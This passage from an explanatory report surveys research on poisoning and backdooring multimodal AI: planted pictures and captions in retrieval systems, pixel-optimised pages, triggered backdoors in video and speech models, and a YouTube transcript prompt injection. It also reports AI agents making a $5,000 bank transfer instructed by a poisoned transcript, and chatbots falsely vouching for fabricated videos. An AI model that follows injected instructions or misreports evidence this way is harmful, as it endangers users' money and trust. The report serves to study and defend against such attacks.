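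The attacker's text appeared more often than the symbol. Braun and colleagues suspect that symbols too faint or incomplete for the checking software to detect sometimes still triggered the text. The software may also have overcounted symbols in some cases. In a separate experiment with pictures only, it detected the rainbow flag in 86.0% of JanusPro's drawings after the word "proud", while people were sure they saw it in 67.0%.

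Another test shows that the picture carries the attack from the prompt to the text. When the researchers linked the trigger word directly to the text instead, the rainbow-flag attack produced both the flag and the text only 14.8% of the time on LIQUID and 22.7% on JanusPro. Apparently, the long sequence of picture tokens between the prompt and the answer weakens the trigger's effect, and the symbol in the picture works better as a cue because it comes right before the text.

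Braun and colleagues consider the attack dangerous partly because the message could be more convincing when the picture and text agree. Because the triggers are everyday ones, ordinary users would also set off the attack by accident. That suits an advertiser, but the developer is more likely to notice it than an attack triggered by rare characters.

The researchers also tested an attack by someone who controls the fine-tuning itself and then publishes the finished model. This is model poisoning rather than data poisoning. With McDonald's branding, smoking and the rainbow flag as targets, the attack produced both outputs between 35.0% and 65.1% of the time. On JanusPro it was less successful on average than planting data, so controlling the training doesn't always make an attack more effective.

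Training LIQUID on each pair in both directions, to produce the picture from the caption and the caption from the picture, largely stopped the data attack. The picture with the pear logo then comes with two competing texts, the original prompt and the attacker's advertisement, which breaks the link between the logo and the advertisement. The attack's success rate in both picture and text fell to zero for the flag, 2.4% for the anarchy symbol and 7.8% for the pear. But the symbol could still appear in the picture alone, and a developer can use the method only if the training data suits both directions.

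### From the laboratory to a working product

The experiments differ most in what the model already knew and in how much of its training data the attacker supplied:

| Experiment | Training | Poisoned pictures | Who could supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis, CLIP | From scratch, 3 million pairs | 3 for one picture, 300 for a backdoor | Anyone whose pictures a developer collects |
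| Nightshade, SDXL | Existing model, trained further | 50 for one word | Anyone whose pictures a developer collects |
| Jang and colleagues | Existing generators, fine-tuned | 25% to 100% of the dataset, or about 5% with a trigger | Someone who publishes a dataset |
| Xu and colleagues | Existing model, fine-tuned on 3,500 pairs | 30 to 50 | A contributor to a dataset |
| Braun and colleagues | Existing models, fine-tuned | 1% of the dataset | A contributor to a dataset, or anyone whose pictures a developer collects |

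Universities can afford to repeat fine-tuning many times, which helps explain why most of the experiments in the table use it. Fine-tuning is also a realistic target, because thousands of people fine-tune open models on data they haven't checked. But these experiments provide little evidence about how likely a stranger is to change a large company's next model. The stranger's pictures would have to pass the company's filters, affect the model despite being mixed with hundreds of millions of others, and still have an effect after later training on clean data.

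Artists who use Nightshade come closest to testing picture poisoning in practice. The tool has been downloaded millions of times, but no developer has announced that it damaged a model, and no outsider has shown that it makes a commercial generator draw the wrong thing. Perhaps filters remove the poisoned pictures, or artists have spread them over too many words to affect any one of them. A developer may also have noticed damage and gone back to an earlier version of its model without telling anyone.

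An outsider would find it hard to prove an attack from the generated pictures alone, because generators make plenty of mistakes that no attacker caused. Even a logo that the prompt didn't ask for may not be a sign of poisoning, because famous brands appear in so many street photographs that a model could learn them from those. A little-known company's logo appearing on backpacks and mugs in many pictures would be much better evidence.

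## How can a planted picture mislead a system that looks things up?

A planted picture can mislead such a system if the software fetches it for a user's question and the model relies on what it shows. In several laboratory tests, one planted item was enough. The highest success rates came when the attacker knew the question in advance and put the false answer in a caption. None of the researchers planted anything in a live search engine.

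### How software fetches and reads a picture

Multimodal RAG is RAG in which the collection includes pictures and a vision-language model writes the answer. Some questions are easier to answer from a picture than from text. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether a certain bird's beak is thicker than its eye is wide.

Software commonly finds the right picture in one of two ways. It can use a model such as CLIP to compare the embeddings of questions and pictures directly, or it can compare the question with captions that a vision-language model wrote for every picture in advance.

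A planted picture has to pass the same two tests as a planted text. Suppose a shopping assistant searches a collection of product photos and reads only the closest match. A user asks whether the Harrow, an invented rival of the Tarnwick water filter, has a lid. It does, but the Tarnwick's maker wants the assistant to say that it doesn't. The maker could plant one of three pictures (the similarity scores are invented):

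| Picture | Similarity to the question | Fetched ahead of the genuine photo? | Answer it would lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photo of the Harrow | 0.31 | – | It has a lid |
| Photo of some other jug without a lid | 0.22 | No | No lid, but the model never sees it |
| Abstract pattern tuned to match the question | 0.40 | Yes | None, because it shows no jug |
| Photo of the Harrow with the lid edited out | 0.32 | Yes | No lid |

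Only the edited photo passes both tests, and it beats the genuine photo by luck. A slightly different edit might have scored 0.30, too low for the assistant to read it. If the assistant read three pictures instead of one, the model would probably receive pictures of the Harrow both with and without a lid and have to answer from conflicting evidence.

### False pictures with false captions

An attacker who controls the caption as well as the picture can state the false answer in words. Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-PoisonRAG*, planted one such picture and caption for each question. They used GPT-4 to write a caption that supported a wrong answer and an image generator to make a matching picture. One question was what colour dress the singer Jennie wore to the 2023 Met Gala. The dress was black, but the planted picture and caption both presented it as white.

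The questions came from two public collections, MultimodalQA (MMQA) and WebQA. Ha and colleagues kept only those that two vision-language models had answered wrongly without retrieval. An attacker who knew nothing about the system could make it give the planned answer to between 22.4% and 46.4% of the MMQA questions, depending on the set-up. If the attacker could use the system's retriever to adjust the picture's pixels, the best result rose to 56.8%. On WebQA, no version of the attack exceeded 23.0%.

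The researchers attribute the weaker result on WebQA to the model reading two items per question, so a genuine item could correct the planted one. That may be part of the reason, but the model was also bad at WebQA before the attack. In the set-up where the poisoned system gave the attacker's answer to 23.0% of questions, the clean system had answered only 26.0% correctly. On MMQA, the figures were 56.8% and 59.2%. On both collections, the poisoned system gave the attacker's answer almost as often as the clean system had given the right one.

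Some systems add a second check, in which a vision-language model looks at the five closest items and keeps the most relevant. This check helped the attacker who knew nothing about the system. With the open model LLaVA, the attack's success rate rose from 22.4% to 40.0% when the checking model could read the captions. The planted picture and caption had to reach only the top five, and the caption suited the question very well.

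*Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied systems in which the user submits a picture with a question. For example, a user might upload a photo of the White House and ask which building it is, while the attacker wants the system to answer "Buckingham Palace". For each question, the researchers planted five picture-text pairs in a collection of 481,782, from which the model read the top three matches. Each planted pair combined the user's photo with a text that repeated the user's question and then gave a passage supporting the false answer. The attack succeeded 98% of the time on average across eight models.

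Liu and colleagues call this a "no-box attack" because the attacker knows nothing about the system. But the attacker does know the exact question and has the user's photo, and a stranger would rarely have either. When a tourist photographs the White House, for example, nobody can have planted a copy of that photo in advance.

The researchers also tried a version that a human moderator would find harder to spot, because the picture agrees with the false text. They made the picture with an image generator, then used software to adjust its pixels so that the picture and text were a closer match to the user's question and photo. This requires access to the retriever, and it succeeded 90% of the time. When they planted the same kind of pair without adjusting the picture or copying the question, the success rate was 2%, because the retriever almost never fetched the pair from the large collection.

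Liu and colleagues plant a picture paired with text. The text contains the false answer, and the picture mainly helps get the pair retrieved. They designed the attack this way because altering pixels to steer an unknown model is slow or unreliable.

### A genuine picture with a false caption

Shops and news archives may control their pictures carefully but let many people write the descriptions. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, therefore left the pictures unchanged and planted only false captions, an attack they call MM-MEPA. They describe a retriever that scores an item by both of its parts:

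score = α × similarity(question, picture) + (1 − α) × similarity(question, caption)

The weight α is between 0 and 1. The attacker can't change the first term, so the caption has to raise the second. For example, if α is 0.5 and the picture similarity is 0.3, raising the caption similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the score from 0.4 to 0.6.

A language model writes several captions that contain a wrong answer. Software discards captions that match the picture too poorly, then picks the remaining one closest to the question. In the paper's example, a user asks what style of earrings the singer P. Susheela is wearing, and the planted caption falsely describes them as studs.

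The paper's abstract gives a success rate of up to 91%. That figure comes from MMQA with one retriever, SigLIP, which had fetched the right evidence for only 15.2% of the questions before the attack. With the other three retrievers, success on MMQA ranged from 36.6% to 53.0%. On WebQA, success ranged from 51.6% to 66.7% with those three and was about 25% with SigLIP. SigLIP's 91.6% on MMQA may therefore reflect its poor retrieval on that collection more than the strength of the attack.

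Edemacu and Shokri count a success whenever the model's answer appears in the planted caption. In one set-up, the retriever fetched the planted caption for 40.4% of the questions, but the success rate was 50.0%. Some successes must therefore have another explanation, such as a short wrong answer that happened to match a word in the caption. The attacker supposedly knows nothing about the retriever, but needs an embedding model to choose the best caption, and the paper doesn't name the one used. If it was the target's own model, the attacker had more help than described.

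The researchers tested two defences. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered the best success rate only from 91.6% to 87.1%, and most of the other success rates also changed little. Comparing each caption with its picture didn't help either, because genuine and planted captions had nearly the same range of similarity scores. This is unsurprising, since the attack had already discarded the captions that matched badly. A caption that says a singer is wearing stud earrings also matches a photo of her well, even if she isn't wearing them.

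### A small edit to a real photo

Liang and colleagues changed the picture but none of the text. One model plans a small change that would make a wrong answer look right, an image editor makes the change, and a model checks the result. In one of their examples, a Rembrandt self-portrait shows the painter with a sword instead of a book.

The attack relies on changing a detail that a caption is likely to omit but a user might ask about. A model asked to caption a photo of a rooster will mainly describe the bird. If the attacker has altered the number of toes, the caption will probably stay the same, so the software still finds the photo and a filter that checks captions is unlikely to flag it. When a user asks how many toes a rooster has, the answering model counts the toes in the altered photo and gives the wrong number.

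The researchers planted one edited picture per question in collections of up to 30,000 everyday photos. With the largest collections, the software fetched the planted picture first and the model gave the attacker's answer in 40.16% to 65.40% of cases. The attacker needed no access to any part of the system. The six answering models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These rates cover only edited pictures that passed the check. The software made one attempt for each of 6,046 questions, and 4,416 of the results (73%) passed. If the rest counted as failed attacks, the rates would range from roughly 29% to 48%. Leaving them out is fair if the attacker can try again or choose another question, but not if the attacker needs a particular false answer.

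The collections may also have made the attack easier. They came from COCO and Flickr30k, two sets of general photos, while the questions were about particular birds, buildings and paintings. Liang and colleagues describe adding the edited pictures to these collections but don't mention adding the originals. If the originals were missing, the system had no equally good match to retrieve instead of the altered rooster, much as a search in a data void may find little besides a planted web page.

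When a model had answered correctly without a picture, the planted picture still changed its answer to the attacker's 62.4% of the time. The researchers had told the model to answer "based on the retrieved image", so this may not mean that models trust pictures over their own knowledge. A system that asked its model to question surprising pictures might do better. Once the model had the picture, changes of colour succeeded 86.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for changes to the position of objects.

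Giving the model three pictures instead of one reduced the success rate from 70.6% to 63.1% in a smaller test that included only cases where the software had ranked the planted picture first.

### Document search that looks at pages

Companies keep much of their knowledge in PDFs, where charts and tables are hard to convert to text. Some systems therefore store a picture of every page and search the pictures. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) planted a single page in collections of 1,000 and 1,538 pages.

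In their strongest attack, the attacker has complete access to the retriever and the answering model. Software takes an unrelated page and adjusts its pixels, within the same 3% limit as in *Shadowcast*, to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = 2 × fetching loss + answer loss

The fetching loss falls as the page's embedding moves closer to the target question and away from other questions. The answer loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the attacker's answer to the target question and correct answers to the others. The page looks almost unchanged to a person.

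With CLIP as the retriever, the software always fetched the planted page first for the target question. With two newer retrievers, ColPali and GME, it did so in 40% to 80% of runs. Each figure is based on only five runs.

Shereen and colleagues scored the answers by their average similarity to the attacker's answer, where 1 means a word-for-word match. The scores ranged from 0.55 to 1.00 when the planted page was the only one the model read. A score of 0.55 doesn't mean the attack worked 55% of the time, because a wrong answer to a question often resembles the right one, so even a useless attack gets a fairly high score. When the researchers prepared pages on one pair of models and tested them on another, the software never fetched the pages, but the score was still 0.46 when the researchers gave the model the page directly.

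An attacker without access to the models could ask an image generator for a page that supports the false answer. Pages from Gemini 2.5 Flash came first in 60% to 100% of runs, but the answers scored only 0.40 to 0.55. Pages from GPT-5 came first in only 20% to 40% of runs but affected the answers more. The researchers think these pages worked because they contained readable text, so this is again largely a text attack.

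The failure on unknown models seems to contradict Ha and colleagues, who adjusted pictures for CLIP and found that they also worked on two similar retrievers. The results may differ because the teams started with different material. A drawing of Jennie in a white dress is relevant to a question about her dress even if the pixel changes have no effect on another retriever, whereas an unrelated page relies on those changes to be retrieved.

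### One item for every question

An attacker can also try to break the whole system by planting a picture that it fetches for every question. CLIP makes this easier because it puts pictures in one region of its embedding space and text in another. If the attacker changes a picture's pixels to move its embedding towards those of the questions, it can end up closer to all of them than any genuine picture.

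Ha and colleagues planted five such pictures with access to only the retriever. The software then fetched the genuine evidence for 1.6% of MMQA questions and for no WebQA questions. When they had access to the whole system, a single planted pair cut accuracy on WebQA to 0% in one set-up, the figure given in the paper's abstract. Accuracy stayed higher in other set-ups, including one where it fell from 51.2% to 23.2% on MMQA.

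Shereen and colleagues tried the same with a page that made the model refuse to answer. With CLIP, the page ranked first for 90% to 98% of questions. With ColPali and GME, it never did, probably in part because these retrievers mix the embeddings of text and pictures more evenly. CLIP dates from 2021, but the version in the experiment still had 7.2 million downloads a month in the autumn of 2025. People would soon notice a system that refuses every question, so this kind of attack suits a saboteur better than someone who wants to spread a false claim.

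### Photos and descriptions in product rankings

Sellers already control both the photo and the description of their products. In *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked product searches where a vision-language model ranks the listings. They made a faint change to the photo and added a fluent passage to the end of the description. Software refined the image change and the passage in turn, adjusting each to fit the latest version of the other.

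According to the abstract, changing the photo and text together raised a product's rank significantly more than changing either alone, but the abstract doesn't give the size of the gain. To calculate the changes, the attacker needs a model whose parameters they can use. If the Tarnwick's maker couldn't get the shop's own model, it would have to use a substitute, and the changes might not work on the shop's model.

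### Why the success rates can't be ranked

The table leaves out the attacks that target every question at once. The collections used by Ha and colleagues and by Edemacu and Shokri consist mainly of evidence for the test questions, and neither paper gives their total size.

| Study and planted item | What the attacker knows about the system | Collection | Items planted per question | What counts as success | Result |
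|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues, picture and caption | Nothing | MMQA | 1 | The answer matches the attacker's | 22.4–46.4% |
| The same, with adjusted pixels | The retriever | MMQA | 1 | The same | 38.4–56.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, copy of the user's photo with text | Nothing, but has the exact question and photo | 481,782 pairs | 5 | GPT-4o judges that the answer matches | 98% on average |
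| The same, with a picture that fits the text | The retriever | 481,782 pairs | 5 | The same | 90% on average |
| Edemacu and Shokri, caption only | Nothing, according to the paper | MMQA | 1 | The answer appears in the planted caption | 36.6–91.6% |
| Liang and colleagues, picture only | Nothing | 30,000 pictures | 1 | The picture comes first and the answer matches | 40.16–65.40% |
| Shereen and colleagues, page image | Everything | 1,000 pages | 1 | Similarity to the attacker's answer, with only that page to read | 0.55–1.00 |
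| Du and colleagues, photo and description | The parameters of a ranking model | Product listings | 1 listing | A higher rank | Better than photo or text alone |

The success rates for false captions (91.6%) and false pictures with captions (46.4%) aren't directly comparable, even though both come from MMQA. Ha and colleagues tested 125 questions that models couldn't answer unaided, while Edemacu and Shokri used 230 without that filter. The two studies also used different retrievers and answering models, and defined success differently. With CLIP as the retriever, the caption attack succeeded 40.1% to 50.0% of the time, so most of its apparent advantage disappears.

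The 98% is also hard to compare, because Liu and colleagues planted five items for a model that read three, so everything it read could have been planted. Liang and colleagues planted only one item, which did not copy the user's wording, and still succeeded about half the time. To find out which attack is strongest, researchers would have to test them all on the same questions, collection and models, with the same number of planted items.

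### From test collections to the web

The picture attack by Liang and colleagues weakened as the collection grew. With CLIP and the COCO photos, the planted picture came first for 88.65% of questions among 1,000 pictures, 74.60% among 10,000 and 66.75% among 30,000. With a newer retriever, the rate fell from 94.60% to 84.05% over the same range. Nobody knows how far these rates would fall in a web index, which holds billions of pages. Size alone isn't a reliable protection, because Liu and colleagues got their items fetched nearly every time from hundreds of thousands of pairs by copying the question.

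On the web, the planted picture would also compete with many genuine pictures of the same subject. Shereen and colleagues didn't test whether their faint pixel changes survive compression, though most of the *Shadowcast* attacks survived it. Visible edits, such as removing the book from Rembrandt's hand, should survive better because compression wouldn't undo them. But AI search mostly gives its models text, so the model might never receive the picture.

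The experiments are much closer to private collections, such as a firm's technical manuals or a shop's product photos. Shereen and colleagues mention Colette, a product that companies can run on their own servers to ask questions about documents stored as page images. An employee or supplier who can add a page to a collection of 1,000 already has the access the experiments assume. If the company uses a public retriever and a public model, that person can download both and prepare the page on their own computer.

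## How far have the attacks spread to video and audio?

Researchers have planted backdoors in video generators and speech models, but in several of the main experiments the attacker also controlled the training. Outside the laboratory, attacks involving video have mostly relied on text, such as a description or a subtitle file. There is no well-documented case of planted recordings changing a commercial video or speech model.

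| What the attacker plants | Laboratory evidence | Cases outside the laboratory | Only expected so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text attached to a video | Planted search snippets change research reports | Hidden subtitles, a doctored transcript, fake support numbers | Routine use by sellers |
| False footage | Chatbots often fail to recognise fakes that users upload | Effect on AI answers unclear | AI search finds a fake clip by itself and repeats its claim |
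| Videos in a training set | Backdoors in video generators | None well documented | A stranger's uploads change a commercial model |
| Sounds in a training set | Backdoors in small and large speech models | None well documented | A stranger's recordings change a commercial model |

### Video pages as text

Some research agents get a fair part of their material from YouTube. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, YouTube accounted for 31.9% of the user-generated pages that Gemini Deep Research cited, second only to Reddit. That was about 200 of Gemini's 5,157 citations, or 4%, including 19 to a single video about cancelling an Xfinity internet contract. YouTube made up 30.7% of the user-generated pages that OmniThink retrieved, but only about 7% for STORM and Co-STORM, which used the same search service.

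A stranger would find it harder to poison the video that OmniThink retrieved for all 11 Roomba questions than to poison a Reddit thread. Only the channel can change a video's title, description or subtitles. Other people can leave a comment, but the search snippet may not include it. The experiment added the planted sentence directly to the snippet, so it did not depend on a comment appearing there. For YouTube, the results therefore apply better to a dishonest channel, or one hijacked by scammers, than to a passing commenter. The fake support numbers in YouTube descriptions are consistent with this, since whoever runs a channel writes its descriptions.

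Attackers can also put instructions in a video's transcript. In May 2023, two months before Bing Chat accepted pictures, Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* described a video whose transcript ended with an instruction to AI systems. A ChatGPT plugin that summarised YouTube videos was vulnerable to it. The plugin only had to read text, so this attack was possible before chatbots could process video.

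In 2025 a YouTuber called f4mi used subtitles to defend her videos against "faceless" channels, which use AI tools to turn other creators' videos into new scripts. She added text to her subtitle files that viewers can't see but that a program receives when it downloads the file. According to Net Influencer, the hidden text mixed public-domain works with AI-generated passages containing deliberate errors.

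PC Gamer's *One YouTuber has been poisoning AI tools that access her videos* says she poisoned the data that the tools "are trained on". But a tool can summarise a video without new training, by reading the subtitles when somebody asks for a summary, so this is closer to retrieval poisoning. Software that transcribes the sound doesn't need the subtitle file, and Fabbri's *How A YouTuber Is Tricking AI Bots That Steal Her Content* notes that the trick isn't foolproof against more advanced transcription tools.

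### Can chatbots recognise a fabricated video?

False footage has become easy to make. In NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora* (2025), the video generator Sora 2 produced realistic videos for 16 of 20 false claims. Five of the 20 claims came from Russian disinformation operations.

Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested whether chatbots could recognise AI-generated videos. They made 20 Sora videos about false claims, uploaded each one to three chatbots, and asked whether it was real and whether AI had generated it. Sora watermarks its videos with a moving logo, but free tools can remove it, so the researchers tested the videos with and without the logo.

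| Chatbot | Failures without the watermark | Failures with the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% (38 of 40) | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% (37 of 40) | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% (31 of 40) | 0% |

Some of the answers also gave false evidence that the fake videos were real. ChatGPT and Gemini said that news sources confirmed, or were consistent with, a fabricated scene of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old. Grok mistook the watermark on another video for the logo of "Sora News", which doesn't exist. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT told the testers this in only 2.5% of tests.

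The failure rates include answers in which the chatbot declined to judge, which is less harmful than calling a fake video real. The test also had no genuine videos for comparison, so it can't distinguish a chatbot that judges badly from one that calls almost everything real. Recognising an AI-generated video is also a different task from rejecting its claim, since a chatbot could correctly say that an event never happened without knowing that the footage was AI-generated.

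The testers also gave the videos to the chatbots, but an attacker who wants to poison AI search needs the software to find them. A fake clip could reach a chatbot indirectly if a user sees it on social media and asks the chatbot about it. AI search that finds a video by itself often reads only the surrounding text, so the false footage would matter mainly by convincing people who then write posts and articles that the search also finds.

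### What time adds

Even a system that processes footage usually samples the frames, because a ten-minute video at 30 frames a second contains 18,000 of them. If the software takes 32 evenly spaced frames, or one about every 19 seconds, a doctored shot lasting three seconds has roughly a 16% chance (3 ÷ 18.75) of being sampled, while one lasting 20 seconds is certain to be. A spoken sentence goes into the transcript wherever it comes in the video. This is another reason to expect planted claims to reach chatbots as words more often than as pictures.

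An attacker can also spread a message over several video frames so that no single frame contains it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *BadVideo* to plant backdoors in text-to-video generators.

Their attack exploits how little of a video a prompt describes. A user who asks for a man loading strawberries into a car doesn't mention the billboards behind him or how the background should change over the next few seconds, so the model has to make up both. If the Tarnwick's maker planted such a backdoor, a kitchen scene might open with a blank poster on the wall and end with the same poster advertising the filter.

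Wang and colleagues made each poisoned training pair by adding a trigger to an ordinary caption and pairing it with a video that contained the planted change. A language model described the video's opening and closing scenes, an image generator drew them, and a video model filled in the frames between. The researchers then fine-tuned two open generators, LaVie and Open-Sora, on a mixture of clean and poisoned pairs. They tried three kinds of change: a message that appears in parts, a background object that turns into something else, and a scene that gradually becomes bleak.

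When the prompt contained the trigger, the planted content appeared in 84.3% to 88.2% of LaVie's videos and 80.5% to 96.4% of Open-Sora's, depending on the kind of change. These figures come from a vision-language model that received every frame, and volunteers who watched a sample of the videos gave broadly similar figures. The planted content sometimes interfered with what the user had asked for. Open-Sora's score on the paper's measure of how well a video keeps the prompt's content fell from 89.6% after clean fine-tuning to between 71.0% and 74.9% with the backdoor active, while LaVie's fell much less.

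In the paper's scenario, a customer gives a model to an outside firm for fine-tuning, and the firm plants the backdoor by changing the dataset. The firm otherwise trains the model normally, so a dishonest supplier of training videos could perhaps do the same. Someone who only uploads videos to the web is in a much weaker position, as with pictures.

*BadDreamer* (2026) extends backdoors to video models that predict how a driving scene will develop, given what the car does. Such a model bases each new frame on earlier ones, so the planted behaviour has to carry over from frame to frame while the predicted scene stays consistent and physically plausible.

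Models that answer questions about videos probably share some weaknesses with those that answer questions about photos. If a model turns sampled frames into numbers with the kind of encoder that *Shadowcast* exploited, altered frames might teach it to misidentify what they show. A system that finds videos by comparing embeddings should also be vulnerable to the attacks on image search. These expectations come from work on still images, though, and frame sampling or video compression could weaken both attacks.

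### Everyday sounds as triggers

Many earlier audio backdoors targeted small classifiers, which choose an answer from a short fixed list. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023) attacked two classifiers that recognised ten spoken keywords. They mixed the sound of rain, a whistle or birdsong into one-second recordings and labelled them with the keyword they wanted the classifier to choose. When these recordings made up 5% of the training set, or about 1,000 recordings, the sound made the classifiers choose that keyword in 96% to nearly 100% of tests. Accuracy on ordinary recordings fell by at most about two percentage points.

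An ultrasonic tone, which people can't hear, worked only 2% to 15% of the time on the same task. The recordings stored 16,000 measurements a second, too few to capture anything above 8,000 hertz, and the tone was at 21,000 hertz. A trigger in sound, like a faint change to a picture, has to survive ordinary processing.

The attacker in this study only has to contribute recordings, which is realistic when a company collects them from the public. A person checking the recordings could notice the wrong labels, so Xin and colleagues also tried leaving the labels correct. With about 1,000 poisoned recordings, this version worked more than 90% of the time on one classifier, but the other classifier needed more recordings. Rain can set off the backdoor without the attacker being present, which makes the attack easy to carry out. It also makes the attack easy to notice, because users will soon complain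 if their voice assistant fails whenever it rains.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026) used a snippet of computer-generated speech to make classifiers label a speaker as angry. Text-to-speech software lets an attacker produce triggers easily and control how they sound. The paper reports high success at "low poisoning ratios", but the lowest ratio in the experiments was 10% of the training set, twice the share in Xin and colleagues' main test.

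### Which part of a speech model carries the backdoor?

A speech language model takes a recording and a written question and answers in text. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) studied one in which an encoder turns sound into numbers, a connector translates those numbers for a language model, and the language model writes the answer. The system can do more than a keyword classifier, but its language model has only 1.1 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial chatbots.

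The trigger was a typewriter click lasting 220 milliseconds, about as loud as the speech. The researchers added it to about 7.5% of the training recordings and changed the emotion label on those recordings to "angry". In separate runs, they did the same with labels for the speaker's gender and age. With the main encoder, the click produced the attacker's answer about 94% of the time on each task. With another encoder, wav2vec 2.0, the rate was 74.1% for emotion, 75.4% for gender and 51.8% for age.

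One click wasn't enough to replace a whole transcript, because the model writes the transcript step by step as it follows the recording, and a click has little effect on words spoken several seconds later. When the researchers repeated the click throughout the recording and poisoned 5% of the data, the model wrote the attacker's sentence 99.2% of the time. In emotion recognition, repeating the click lowered the attack's success rate by about 10 percentage points, perhaps because the model then treated it as background noise.

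Fortier and colleagues also trained one part at a time on the poisoned data, keeping clean versions of the others fixed:

| Part trained on poisoned data | Attacker's sentence in the transcript | Emotion given as "angry" |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Encoder only | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector only | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Language model only | 0.0% | 57.1% |

The encoder can apparently carry the backdoor almost by itself, which matters because developers often download ready-made encoders. When the researchers reused a poisoned encoder and trained the other two parts on clean data, the click still produced "angry" 63.5% of the time, though it no longer changed the transcript. The rate was 19.1% with a reused poisoned connector and 17.2% with a reused poisoned language model, close to the 16.7% expected from random guessing among six emotions.

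In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) attacked acoustic foundation models, which are general speech models that developers adapt to tasks such as transcription or checking a speaker's identity. In this model poisoning attack, the attacker downloads a ready-made model, trains it to produce useless output when a siren sounds, and publishes the altered copy.

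A transcription system that used the altered model got 11.5% of words wrong on ordinary recordings, about the same as a clean one. With the siren added digitally, the error rate rose to 99.9%. When the researchers played the speech and the siren through loudspeakers a metre from a microphone, it was still above 80%. The clean system's error rate was about 25% under those conditions, so the noise itself caused a small part of the increase. The siren also made the altered model worse at all eight other tasks the researchers tried. The attacker can make the system fail but can't choose its answer, because the victim decides what to use the model for after downloading it.

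A trigger can also depend on the order of sounds, which makes the backdoor much less likely to go off by accident. In another version, a beep followed by a dog's bark raised the error rate to 81.9%, while a bark followed by a beep left it at 12.5%.

### A person's own voice

A sound trigger works only if someone or something makes the sound near the microphone. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement by using one person's voice as the trigger. The attack starts whenever that person speaks, whatever they say, and the transcript contains no sign of the trigger.

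Researchers first trained speech models to distinguish between speakers, then fine-tuned them on recordings of the actor Judi Dench with false transcripts, mixed with correctly transcribed recordings of other people. Two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes generated by voice-cloning software were enough. In tests on other real recordings of her, OpenAI's Whisper-medium transcribed her words as "I am hacked" 90.2% of the time, and Nvidia's Parakeet 97.0%. For other speakers in the same collection of recordings, the rates were 1.7% and 0%.

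The attack was less reliable with other voices. On Whisper-medium, the average success rate for four other actors ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%. The attack was also less selective on models that feed sound directly into a language model. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B wrote the planted phrase for 92.4% of Dench's clips, but also for 19.5% of the clips in one collection of other people's speech, a rate users would surely notice.

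Krčo and colleagues also trained Whisper to reverse the meaning of Dench's sentences by adding or removing a "not", which is harder to notice than replacing a transcript with a fixed phrase. This attack worked only 35.0% of the time and made the model noticeably worse at transcribing everyone's speech.

In their most worrying test, Whisper ended 93.2% of its transcripts of Dench's recordings with an added instruction to transfer $5,000. The researchers then gave a sample of these transcripts to AI agents with access to a simulated bank. Claude Opus made the transfer in 82.3% of cases and Claude Haiku in 47.9%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 77% of Dench's recordings would lead to a transfer with Opus, and about 45% with Haiku. The agents received the transcript as the user's own message, so the instruction looked less suspicious than it would have on a web page.

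Krčo and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the fine-tuning and that the victim uses the model as delivered. In tests on two of the other voices, further training on clean speech almost eliminated the backdoor in Whisper, though it often survived in a smaller Qwen model. Someone who supplied the fine-tuning data without running the training might still be able to plant the simplest version of the backdoor. When the researchers skipped the step that teaches the model to distinguish between speakers, "I am hacked" still appeared 84.9% of the time, about as often as with that step. The attacker would need to supply a large part of the dataset, because the researchers repeated the poisoned clips 12 times.

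## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Some defences stop particular attacks with few drawbacks, but none reliably stops a plain, well-written falsehood on a question that few legitimate pages answer. It is easy to check that a file hasn't changed since somebody listed it, but much harder to check that its author was honest, and most defences that try also discard good material or slow the system down.

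### Checking what goes into a collection

The cheapest defence is to check each downloaded picture against its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The maintainers of six picture collections now publish these hashes. Developers can discard any picture whose hash doesn't match, which stops split-view poisoning through lapsed domains. The check doesn't catch pictures that were already poisoned when the maintainers listed them. It also discards some good pictures, because a website that merely shrinks or recompresses a picture changes its hash too.

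Frontrunning needs a different remedy, since the false text is on Wikipedia when the snapshot software copies the article. Carlini and colleagues, who described both attacks, suggested copying articles in random order, so that an attacker can't time an edit, or giving volunteers time to revert recent edits before the snapshot becomes final. The delay does little harm, because a training set is months old by the time anyone uses the model. But volunteers can only revert vandalism they notice. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech cite the "Zhemao hoaxes", hundreds of fake articles on Russian history that a single editor wrote for Chinese Wikipedia and that nobody discovered for over a decade.

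Developers can also exclude sites known for propaganda, as the makers of TildeOpen did. A blocklist is easy to apply, but it misses copies on other sites, which made up most of the Chinese state material that Waight and colleagues found. Accepting only approved sites would keep out more propaganda, but it would also exclude most of the web.

Official guidance mostly recommends this kind of record-keeping. The data-security sheet that the US agency CISA and its partners issued in 2025 advises developers to verify hashes and record where their data came from. This is sensible advice against tampering, but a perfect record of the source of the Tarnwick's invented laboratory result would list the maker's website without showing that the result was false.

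### Comparing pictures with their captions

Before training on image-text pairs, a developer can use a model such as CLIP to compare each picture with its caption and remove the pairs that match worst. This catches crude attacks but misses attacks such as *Shadowcast*, whose texts match what a person sees in the pictures.

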